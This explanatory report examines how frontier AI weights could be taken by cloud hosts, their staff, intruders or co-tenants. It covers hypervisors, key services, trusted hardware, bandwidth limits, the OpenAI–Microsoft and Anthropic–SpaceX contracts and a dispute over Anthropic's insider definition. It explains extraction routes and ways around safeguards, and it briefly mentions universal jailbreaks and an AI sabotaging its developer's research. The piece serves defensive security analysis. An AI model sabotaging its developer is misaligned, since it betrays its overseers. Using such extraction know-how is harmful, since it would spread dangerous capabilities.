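# Protecting frontier model weights when hosting partners hold privileged access

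## What a hosting company can reach

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using enormous amounts of data. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, try to keep the weights secret, partly to protect their investment and partly because anyone who obtains the weights also gets any dangerous capabilities the model has. But they mostly run these models on other companies' computers. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation*, by the research group Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Some of those partners also sell their own models.

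The model owner trained the model and wants to keep its weights secret. The host owns or operates the machines that run the model, which gives it privileged access, meaning access that can override a customer's own protections. The host may control the firmware, the encryption keys, the physical machine, or the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones). The danger depends on what the host can reach, which safeguard is supposed to restrain it, whether anyone outside the host can check that safeguard, and how anyone would notice if it failed.

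### Why a copy is enough

Running a stolen frontier model takes far less money, data and know-how, and far fewer chips, than training one. RAND (2024), a US research organization, lists two requirements in its study of weight security: computing power, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the gap between training and running costs makes weights worth stealing. A host already owns suitable hardware, which most other thieves would have to rent or buy.

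The owner's usage monitoring and account bans are part of the service around the model, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. The owner also cannot recall the stolen copy.

Encryption gives the weights only limited protection, because the chips need their actual values to answer a prompt. The chips convert the user's input into numbers and multiply them by the weights, layer after layer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, treats full access to the weights as a requirement of inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for computing on data without decrypting it, is not yet practical at this scale. The weights therefore exist in readable form somewhere on the host's premises.

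### Renting machines, or letting the host run the model

Under infrastructure rental, the host supplies virtual machines, storage, private networks, accelerators (specialized chips, usually GPUs, that do the arithmetic) and often key management. The model owner builds and runs its own service on this infrastructure. Under host-run inference, the host also operates the service and sells access to the model through its own interface. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services as examples.

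The hosting arrangement determines who has administrator access. *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, keeps a dedicated deployment account for each model provider on Bedrock, which the provider cannot access. AWS presents this as privacy protection for customers, because the model's maker does not receive their prompts. It also means the model owner cannot directly observe the environment where its weights run. Bedrock carries both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out rules for both.

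Product names are a poor guide to who runs a model and where. When AWS (2026) launched "Claude Platform on AWS" on May 11, Anthropic operated the service and processed customer data outside AWS's security boundary. By November, the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, described inference on AWS infrastructure, except for workspaces created before September 18, though Anthropic still ran the software. On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, Microsoft runs inference for OpenAI's models, as the trade publication InfoQ (2026) reported in July, while Anthropic runs it for Claude, as Microsoft confirms. Customers who buy Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform, can choose between Azure's infrastructure and Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Given who owns the chips, "Anthropic infrastructure" presumably means capacity that Anthropic rents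 and manages.

The evidence for Vertex AI is thinner. Sondre (2026), a user of Microsoft's support forum, wrote in April that Claude on Vertex AI runs on Google's own infrastructure, and quoted Anthropic's documentation in support. SpaceX agreed in May to give Anthropic computing capacity at its Colossus and Colossus II sites, according to a SpaceX stock-market filing that the software developer Willison (2026) excerpted on his blog. Google hosts its own lab, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI computing capacity, and DeepMind draws on Google's share.

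The table gives the main relationships in late 2026, with the date of the evidence for each.

| Model owner | Whose machines | Who runs inference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon (Bedrock) | AWS | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon (Claude Platform on AWS) | Anthropic | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft (Foundry, Azure option) | Anthropic | InfoQ, July 2026; Microsoft, undated |
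| Anthropic | Google (Vertex AI) | Google | Sondre, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX (Colossus, Colossus II) | Not specified | SpaceX filing in Willison, May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft (Azure's own OpenAI service) | Microsoft | InfoQ, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Amazon (Bedrock) | AWS | AWS, undated |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle and others | OpenAI, on rented capacity | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Google | Google | Google | Epoch AI, undated |

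### The path of the weights through a rented data center

Suppose a model owner rents ordinary servers, with no special hardware protection, and encrypts its weights before uploading them. The file first sits in a storage bucket on the host's disks. The host can copy the file and see its size and when machines read it, but cannot read its contents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief keeps the encrypted file until the key leaks or better codebreaking can decrypt it. A careless backup elsewhere can also undo the encryption of the main copy.

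To load the model, a server must get the key from a key management system (KMS), a service that holds encryption keys and controls who may use them. The host's own KMS is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the host has both network and physical access to it, and could bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights. Anyone with permission to edit those rules could also decrypt the weights. The model owner can instead run a KMS on its own machine, possibly at a different cloud company. This removes the host's control over the rules, but it is difficult to engineer and adds an outside connection that must be secured. It also controls only the release of the key. Once an ordinary server has the key, it decrypts the weights into memory that the host controls.

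In a standard virtual machine, the hypervisor can read that memory. Bare metal, a whole physical machine that one customer rents without the host's virtualization layer, removes the hypervisor, but the host still controls the firmware and hardware. The technical answer is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed so that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read its memory. Processing data inside such areas is called confidential computing. The industry, government and civil society leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth in importance among the tasks facing AI security.

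The weights move from the server's main memory to the accelerators. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them only in their own private memory. If the operator does not use such a feature, the weights are unencrypted during the transfer. Debugging tools such as memory dumps can also expose what is in an accelerator's memory unless they are disabled.

Large models need many accelerators working together, and the links between them are another part of the path. Claude on Azure, for instance, runs on Nvidia systems connected by InfiniBand, a high-speed data center network, according to Microsoft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their analysis, so a model owner who followed their design exactly would still have to secure them separately.

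A hosting company's staff can also reach a customer's server through the control plane, the set of administrative interfaces they use to create, copy, reconfigure or shut down cloud services. An engineer who cannot log in to the server may still be able to use these interfaces to duplicate it or change its security policy.

Someone at a keyboard can follow most of this path, but physical access is a separate problem. A person in the building can tamper with equipment, as can someone who handles it before installation, and some physical attacks recover data directly from memory hardware. RAND treats unauthorized physical access as its own category of attack and cautions that strength against one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes a copy sent over the network easier to spot, but network monitoring cannot detect someone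 carrying a disk out of the building.

### Four threats, and the difference between theft and misuse

A dishonest employee of the host has only the access that comes with the job. Approval rules, logs and colleagues make that access harder to misuse, and the employer has a strong incentive to catch the person. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that organizations should put serious effort into addressing it.

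None of those restraints binds the host acting as a company, because it writes the approval rules and keeps the logs. For example, AWS describes Bedrock as having "zero operator access", but that assurance is about AWS's operators, and AWS itself designed and maintains the system behind it. Against the company as a whole, a model owner has contracts, the law, the host's reputation, and whatever technical barriers the host cannot remove. A host could take the weights out of commercial rivalry or under pressure from a government. RAND expects weights to be significantly harder for organizations to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

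An outsider who breaks into the host's systems may gain much the same access as the host, and contracts won't stop them. The weights could therefore be at risk even if the host is honest. This is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls every machine and network resource outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), whether through a cyberattack or a recruited insider.

Another tenant, meaning a customer who shares the same cloud's machines or networks, starts with much less access, only a legitimate account. To reach someone else's weights, the tenant needs a flaw in the isolation between customers, such as one that lets them escape their own virtual machine into the hypervisor. A tenant who reaches the hypervisor may see what the host sees on that machine.

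Each of these parties could also do harm without taking the weights. Someone with a stolen login or a staff account with excessive permissions can use the model. The owner or the host can end this misuse by cutting off access, and the service's records may show what the person asked for, but neither can cut off a thief who has a copy of the weights. Hardware that keeps the weights from leaving does not prevent misuse by someone the service accepts as a user. The distinction between misuse and theft is not always clear, since RAND counts distillation, training a second model on the first one's answers, as a way to steal a model, although the thief never touches the file.

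Host-run inference also changes who watches for misuse. AWS's *Data retention* describes a Bedrock mode in which AWS staff may review customers' inputs and outputs and the model provider does not. Some providers require such review by Amazon before they allow access to their models. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps suspicious traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks; for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic. In the staff-review mode, the model owner depends on the host to notice misuse, including misuse by the host's own staff.

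### RAND's scale, and what has leaked so far

To compare defenses, RAND grades them by the attackers they can withstand:

- Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely stop amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional but opportunistic attackers, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
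- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

A host is hard to place on this scale, which sorts attackers mainly by skill and resources. RAND notes that at SL1, organizations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers. By SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at security-critical points, which rules out relying on much of what an ordinary host offers.

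Few thefts of frontier weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. It attributed neither leak to a host. That count is more than two years old and was never a survey of hosts, so it doesn't show whether anyone has taken weights through one. Any public count is also probably incomplete. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

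## Two hosting contracts: OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with SpaceX

A model owner's first protection against a host acting as a company is the contract. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are nearly opposite. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models, so it can lawfully do much of what would be theft at another host, and OpenAI's protection depends on which uses the license permits. SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic while building a competing model, Grok, and its description of the deal in its stock-market registration mentions no right to use Anthropic's models.

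### Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. When OpenAI reorganized as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Microsoft's stake came to about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. The companies signed a new agreement at the same time. OpenAI's (2025) summary of it divides Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) into two groups with different end dates.

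Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. These include models that OpenAI builds after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI has described as AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as a person. Microsoft's rights to those later models come "with appropriate safety guardrails", which OpenAI did not define. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems, last until an independent expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, or through 2030, whichever comes first.

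Microsoft's rights to the weights are among its longer-lasting ones. OpenAI said that model weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models do not count as research, and confirmed that Microsoft keeps its rights to all of them. It listed no separate end date for these rights, so the 2032 date for models presumably applies. Microsoft therefore already has the computing power and the architecture that an ordinary thief would still have to obtain.

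Models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research are an exception, because the agreement counts them as research. Microsoft's rights to such a model could end years before its rights to one that OpenAI sells publicly, so OpenAI's decision about whether to release a model affects how long Microsoft may use it.

The agreement allows Microsoft to compete with OpenAI by pursuing AGI alone or with other partners, and anticipates that it might use OpenAI's IP to do so. If Microsoft uses that IP to develop models before OpenAI declares AGI, those models are subject to computing power thresholds, which are presumably upper limits. OpenAI said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time, but it did not publish the figures or say who would measure compliance.

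A model owner cannot easily police a limit like this. A log entry showing that staff had copied the weights to another cluster would be strong evidence of theft at an ordinary host, but at Microsoft the copying might be licensed. To find a breach, OpenAI would need to know why Microsoft copied the weights and how much computing power it then used, and Microsoft would hold most of those records. The expert panel would not catch misuse by Microsoft, because its announced task is to verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI.

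The panel removed one control that OpenAI had over its host. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI alone decided when it had reached AGI. Fortune noted that this gave OpenAI possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement the same day that Microsoft's license was still exclusive and that the process for determining AGI had not changed. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft for its business customers.

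Under the statement, stateless requests to OpenAI's models, which the service handles without any memory of earlier requests, would still run on Azure even if they resulted from a collaboration with Amazon. Amazon therefore did not need to hold the weights for that kind of access.

Two months later the companies dropped that restriction. On April 27 Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that makes its license non-exclusive and lets OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud.

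| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI may offer its API | Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
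| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 whatever OpenAI's progress, up to a total cap |
| Thresholds on Microsoft's own AGI work | Computing power, figures unpublished | Not mentioned |

The amendment ended Microsoft's exclusivity, but nothing in the announcement indicates that Microsoft lost any access to the weights. The amendment also lets OpenAI place the weights with more hosts, and AWS now runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock. OpenAI has to trust the staff, systems and contract of each new host.

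AGI's role in the contract is less clear than before. As Quartz (2026) pointed out, Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI to work out what the two companies owe each other. The expert panel may still decide when the research rights end; the April announcement neither revoked nor confirmed that term.

The companies have also not announced what happens to Microsoft's copies after 2032. A license can require the holder to delete its copies and certify the deletion. The owner would then have to trust the certificate or find a way to check it.

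### Anthropic's lease from a rival

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI, the maker of Grok, in January 2026. In May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, gaining more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*.

SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its stock-market registration. In the passage that Willison excerpted, Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity ramps up. Either party can end the contract on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title.

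The deal helped both companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that SpaceX had capacity Grok's users did not need, and that leasing it out would avoid a multibillion-dollar write-down just before SpaceX sold shares to the public. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX also had technical reasons, having struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

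Anthropic's agreements cover both Colossus 1 and Colossus II, and SpaceX stated in the same registration that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Anthropic was therefore renting capacity at a site where its host was training a competing model. Early reports had wrongly described the two companies as separated, with Anthropic in Colossus 1 and xAI in Colossus II.

SpaceX's description does not cover how it separates the two companies' machines, who holds the encryption keys or who operates the servers. Even on bare metal, physical access would remain the part of the problem Anthropic is least able to solve alone.

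### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal. After spending time with its senior staff, he wrote that he was impressed, and he compared the lease to SpaceX's practice of launching satellites for competitors on fair terms. He added that SpaceX reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI took actions that harm humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

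SpaceX's registration passage contains no such condition. The notice clause would give SpaceX the same result more slowly, since SpaceX can give notice without a reason. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes posts in which Musk also gave a more ordinary motive. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because he thought it might need the compute back.

A host that takes back its machines doesn't automatically get the weights, but it could then take them more easily. A tenant has to erase its disks and withdraw its keys before it leaves. Ninety days should be enough for that, but a sudden repossession might leave readable data behind.

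The companies have since amended the agreements several times. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's filings with Anthropic's registration statement, which contains the newer terms. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice, but only after an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. In June the initial period had been three months. To take the machines back before January, SpaceX would need grounds other than the notice clause.

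SpaceX did not file the agreements themselves. In May the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked whether it had considered filing them as exhibits. A company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on these, because either party could leave on 90 days' notice and, given the shortage of frontier computing capacity, it could easily find other customers or use the machines for its own models. By the third quarter, one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion. Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic, but SpaceX's filings do not name it.

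### What Anthropic discloses about its dependence on hosts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of its stock-market listing, shows investors in much more detail how much the company needs its hosts. According to Forlini's summary in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), Anthropic's success depends on access to computing power, and it plans to set up data centers of its own.

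*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out the figures added by an amendment on November 2. Anthropic's commitments of all kinds total about $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that is in arrangements that a party could terminate or that depend on conditions, such as whether the supplier can obtain financing, facilities or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on a facility. A new risk factor is that some providers need outside financing to buy chips, and without it the promised capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive.

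These passages are about supply, which affects security because it determines how hard a model owner can bargain. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing capacity, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year commitments. A company that pays a premium because it cannot wait is in a weak position to insist on inspections or to leave a host whose safeguards it finds inadequate.

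Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes online. Under this program, called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips in facilities reserved for its own use. This should keep other tenants out, but the landlord, the chip lessor and the maintenance contractors may each still need some physical access.

### What a contract can do

Two kinds of clause limit a host's conduct. A purpose limit restricts the host to certain uses of the weights, such as only running the owner's service. A confidentiality clause requires the host to keep the weights secret and can specify which staff may handle them. Without such clauses, the parties would have to argue about whether the host did anything wrong.

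Contractual audit rights let the owner, or an assessor it appoints, inspect the host's records and premises. An auditor can test whether approval rules exist and whether staff follow them, but usually sees only a sample from one period. Copying the weights also leaves the original unchanged, so inspecting the original would not reveal a theft. A breach-notice clause requires the host to report a security incident, often by a deadline. This helps when an outsider breaks in and the host notices, but it is close to useless if the host itself took the weights, because the host would have to report its own theft.

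Damages clauses determine who pays and how much. Companies often agree in advance on a cap that may be far below the value of the weights.

Only a few of these terms are public in either case. OpenAI and Microsoft have announced one purpose limit (the computing thresholds), the unexplained guardrails and the end dates. The SpaceX passage covers capacity, price, duration and termination. Neither disclosure covers confidentiality, audits, breach notice or damages. Companies rarely put such clauses in a press release or a summary for investors, so their absence is no evidence about what the contracts contain, but outsiders cannot judge how well the contracts protect the weights without them.

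Trade-secret law gives the owner a claim that does not depend on the parties' contract. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner has to show that the information is valuable because it is secret and that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A court can then order the defendant to stop using the information and award damages for the owner's losses and the defendant's gains. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages. In extraordinary circumstances, it can also order officers to seize property without warning the defendant.

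Trade secret law would apply differently to the two hosts. If SpaceX copied Claude's weights without permission, Anthropic would have a fairly simple claim, provided it could prove the copying. OpenAI would first have to show that Microsoft had gone beyond its license, since using a secret with the owner's consent is not misappropriation. The contract would also be evidence of whether the owner took reasonable measures to protect the secret, as the law requires. A defendant could argue that an owner who placed readable weights on a rival's machines with few safeguards had not done so. If someone published the weights, they would no longer be secret, so the owner could still sue the person responsible but would have little claim against people who downloaded them later.

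### Whether a host has too much to lose

Customers usually trust a host because stealing from them would be bad for its business. At full delivery, SpaceX would collect about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic. Google, which also trains frontier models, has signed a similar contract worth $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. If SpaceX were proven to have stolen from either company, it would probably lose both as customers, and few other AI companies would want to replace them.

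Microsoft has even more at stake, because misusing OpenAI's weights would damage its own investment. It owns about 27% of OpenAI by the October 2025 figures, receives a share of its revenue, and has a contract under which OpenAI buys an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also has little reason to steal weights that it may lawfully use until 2032, though that gives no protection against use beyond the license.

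This argument is serious and probably explains why model owners are willing to rent from competitors at all. It is strongest for open theft by a company that expects to stay in the hosting business for years.

The fear of losing customers is a weaker deterrent to theft in SpaceX's case. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity. It was describing an ordinary end to the contract, and a theft would scare off many of those customers. But customers who are short of computing power may overlook a lot, as Anthropic did when it signed with SpaceX even though Elon Musk had recently called Anthropic evil.

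Repeat business also deters a host from cheating only while the host expects that business to continue. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would drop the SpaceX lease first, because it is expensive and easy to end. Musk has said that SpaceX may want the machines for itself. As a lease nears its end, the host has less future revenue to lose by cheating, but a competitor's weights may be worth as much to it as before.

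Even a very large penalty deters a host less if the host is unlikely to be caught. The host keeps many of the relevant logs, and the model continues to work normally after someone copies it. If SpaceX trained Grok on the answers of a copied Claude, the evidence might never leave SpaceX's own systems.

The argument does not apply to employees and intruders, who could sell a copy of the weights without sharing SpaceX's losses, such as future contracts. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique of Anthropic's safety policy, makes the related point that a lab's weights are no more secure than the companies that supply its computing power.

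Once a copy of the weights has leaked, the law can mainly offer money, and there may not be enough to cover the losses. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole insurance industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning covers AI incidents in general, but a stolen model used for a major attack could cause losses on that scale, and many of the victims would have no contract with the developer or the host.

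Even if a host paid the owner in full for leaked weights, it could not make them secret again. Some financial custodians are strictly liable for lost assets, so they must make good the loss even if they were not careless, but they can do so by buying identical shares or bonds. A court could order SpaceX or Microsoft to delete every copy it holds, and both have reason to obey an American judge. But the order would not help against a buyer nobody can identify, or one in a country whose courts will not enforce it.

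## Who counts as an insider: the dispute over Anthropic's security standard

Contracts between model owners and hosts are mostly secret, but model owners also make public promises about how well they protect their weights. In November 2025 a critic on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, accused Anthropic of breaking its promise to protect Claude's weights from corporate espionage teams. The critic argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Claude in their own data centers, could take the weights if a senior executive decided to. Two Anthropic employees disagreed, and much of the argument was about whether people who work for a host are "insiders".

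### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

The promise was part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required stronger protections for models with more dangerous capabilities. These protections were called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's Security Levels. The ASL-3 Security Standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had to be "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal these models' weights.

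The standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state-sponsored programs that attack widely without singling out a target. It did not cover state-sponsored programs that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws. Anthropic left these groups out because it judged that a model at this level would not make them much more dangerous.

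A footnote to "internal employees" narrowed the promise. Anthropic undertook to control "basic insider risk", which comes from insiders who have no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated insider risk", which comes from insiders who have permanent access or can request temporary access. The labels describe a person's access, not skill, so an expert hacker in Anthropic's sales department without such access would be a basic insider.

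Most of that exclusion was new. Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that day it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and everyone working under a state's influence. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. Eight days after the amendment, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

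Anthropic gave a reason for each type of danger. For weapons, it feared large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a prompting trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft, and that relatively few employees could steal the weights anyway. For models that automate research, it was more worried about the AI sabotaging Anthropic's own work.

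This reasoning has a gap, because one thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders. One participant in the later dispute pointed out that organized criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access.

A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Moving the weights to Amazon's machines therefore did not lower the standard, but Anthropic promised to publish only summaries of its safeguards reports.

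Outsiders had few ways to check compliance. Anthropic planned audits and tests by independent experts, but the findings would go to its own management. An annual third-party review would examine only whether the company had followed its procedures, not the results. If the wording was ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

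### The controls Anthropic described

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4, describes a selection of more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company devices block software that Anthropic has not approved. Changes to sensitive code need extra review, and decoy systems help reveal intruders. Anthropic's earlier plans for these decoys included fake model weights.

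Hosts and other partners needed equivalent controls. Anthropic's list includes multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, separation between systems, audit logs, penetration testing, prior approval for access to a model deployment, and "insider threat protections". These controls mainly restrain the host's individual employees rather than the host as a company.

None of the six categories of attack that Anthropic considered describes a host that decides to take the weights itself. Anthropic listed attacks on cloud providers as a supply-chain risk, with the provider as the victim. Its examples of physical attacks were break-ins at offices and the coercion of employees.

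### How much time a bandwidth limit buys

Anthropic considered one of these controls, a limit on outbound bandwidth, more unusual and experimental than the others. It restricts how fast data can leave the secure environment where the weights are. Because the weight files are so large, a low limit slows their transfer, which gives a security system more time to detect and block it.

Anthropic did not publish the limit or the size of its models. For example, one terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) would take about 9 days to send at 10 megabits per second, but about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A security team has a fair chance of noticing a nine-day transfer, but would probably have to rely on an automatic block to stop a 13-minute one.

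A model owner can lower the bandwidth limit only so far, because the model's answers have to leave the environment that holds the weights. The owner also needs to send new weights to its hosts, presumably through an approved exception. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the bandwidth controls preliminary and said it expected limits to eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

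A bandwidth limit works against an intruder because the intruder has to send the weights through a connection that someone else controls. A host may control that connection itself. Its network administrators might be able to raise the limit or copy the data before the limit applies. They could also move the weights to another machine in the same building, so that nothing crosses the boundary. A technician at the host who has no authority over the network would still face the limit on anything sent through it. Bandwidth limits are therefore useful against intruders and many individual employees, but a model owner can't rely on them against the host company itself. Anthropic did not include bandwidth limits in its list of controls for partners.

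### The case that hosts' staff are not insiders

The critic based his argument on the policy's wording. Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude. Claude was available in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. He inferred that the weights were in many ordinary commercial data centers.

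He argued that an executive at one of these companies could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Anthropic probably had no cameras there and no way to be sure that the host had not altered the access logs. Even with cameras, it could not easily confirm that they covered the right servers. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights. As evidence, he cited the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which recommends protections that he said most data centers did not yet have.

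He considered two exclusions that might have supported Anthropic's position. He thought the exclusion for about ten exceptionally capable groups did not apply, because someone with physical access would need neither a state's backing nor a new kind of attack. If Amazon and Google were capable enough to be on that list, many other organizations would be too, and the total would be well above ten.

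The other possibility was the exclusion for sophisticated insiders. The critic said everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, and he thought the term might at most include contractors. He argued that the broader reading would let Anthropic send unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company, in return for a promise not to use them, without breaching its policy.

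He objected more to Anthropic's promise than to the danger. He did not think hosting Claude this way was especially reckless, and he thought Anthropic could reasonably say openly that it was not yet defending against major American competitors. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three hosts had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would likely follow a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was also a serious crime with an enormous penalty.

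### The replies from Clinton and Karnofsky

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models and had made no exceptions for the cloud deployments the critic had named. He added that he could not discuss specific partnerships. The critic then asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with senior executives' support. According to the critic, Clinton answered briefly that the May 14 amendment addressed the concern.

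These answers are consistent, but the second makes the first much less reassuring. Anthropic applies the same standard in the hosts' data centers as in its own systems, so the standard's exclusions apply there too.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said that the attack was out of scope and that the amendment made this clear. To support his broad reading of "insider," he pointed to the definition used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which includes vendors and contractors with authorized access. He considered this a natural category because people with authorized access are hard to defend against for similar reasons, whoever employs them. A company also has its own reasons to keep this group small and vet its members.

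Karnofsky also doubted that the attack was realistic. He did not think hosts had teams dedicated to stealing from their partners, or that executives would be likely to approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. At the current level of capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and did not think theft by a host would add much to that risk.

The policy's wording favors the critic. Anthropic attached its definitions to the phrase "internal employees", and it justified the amendment by citing the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. Karnofsky's best textual argument is that the definitions depend on access to systems and do not mention an employer, so a technician at Amazon could meet them.

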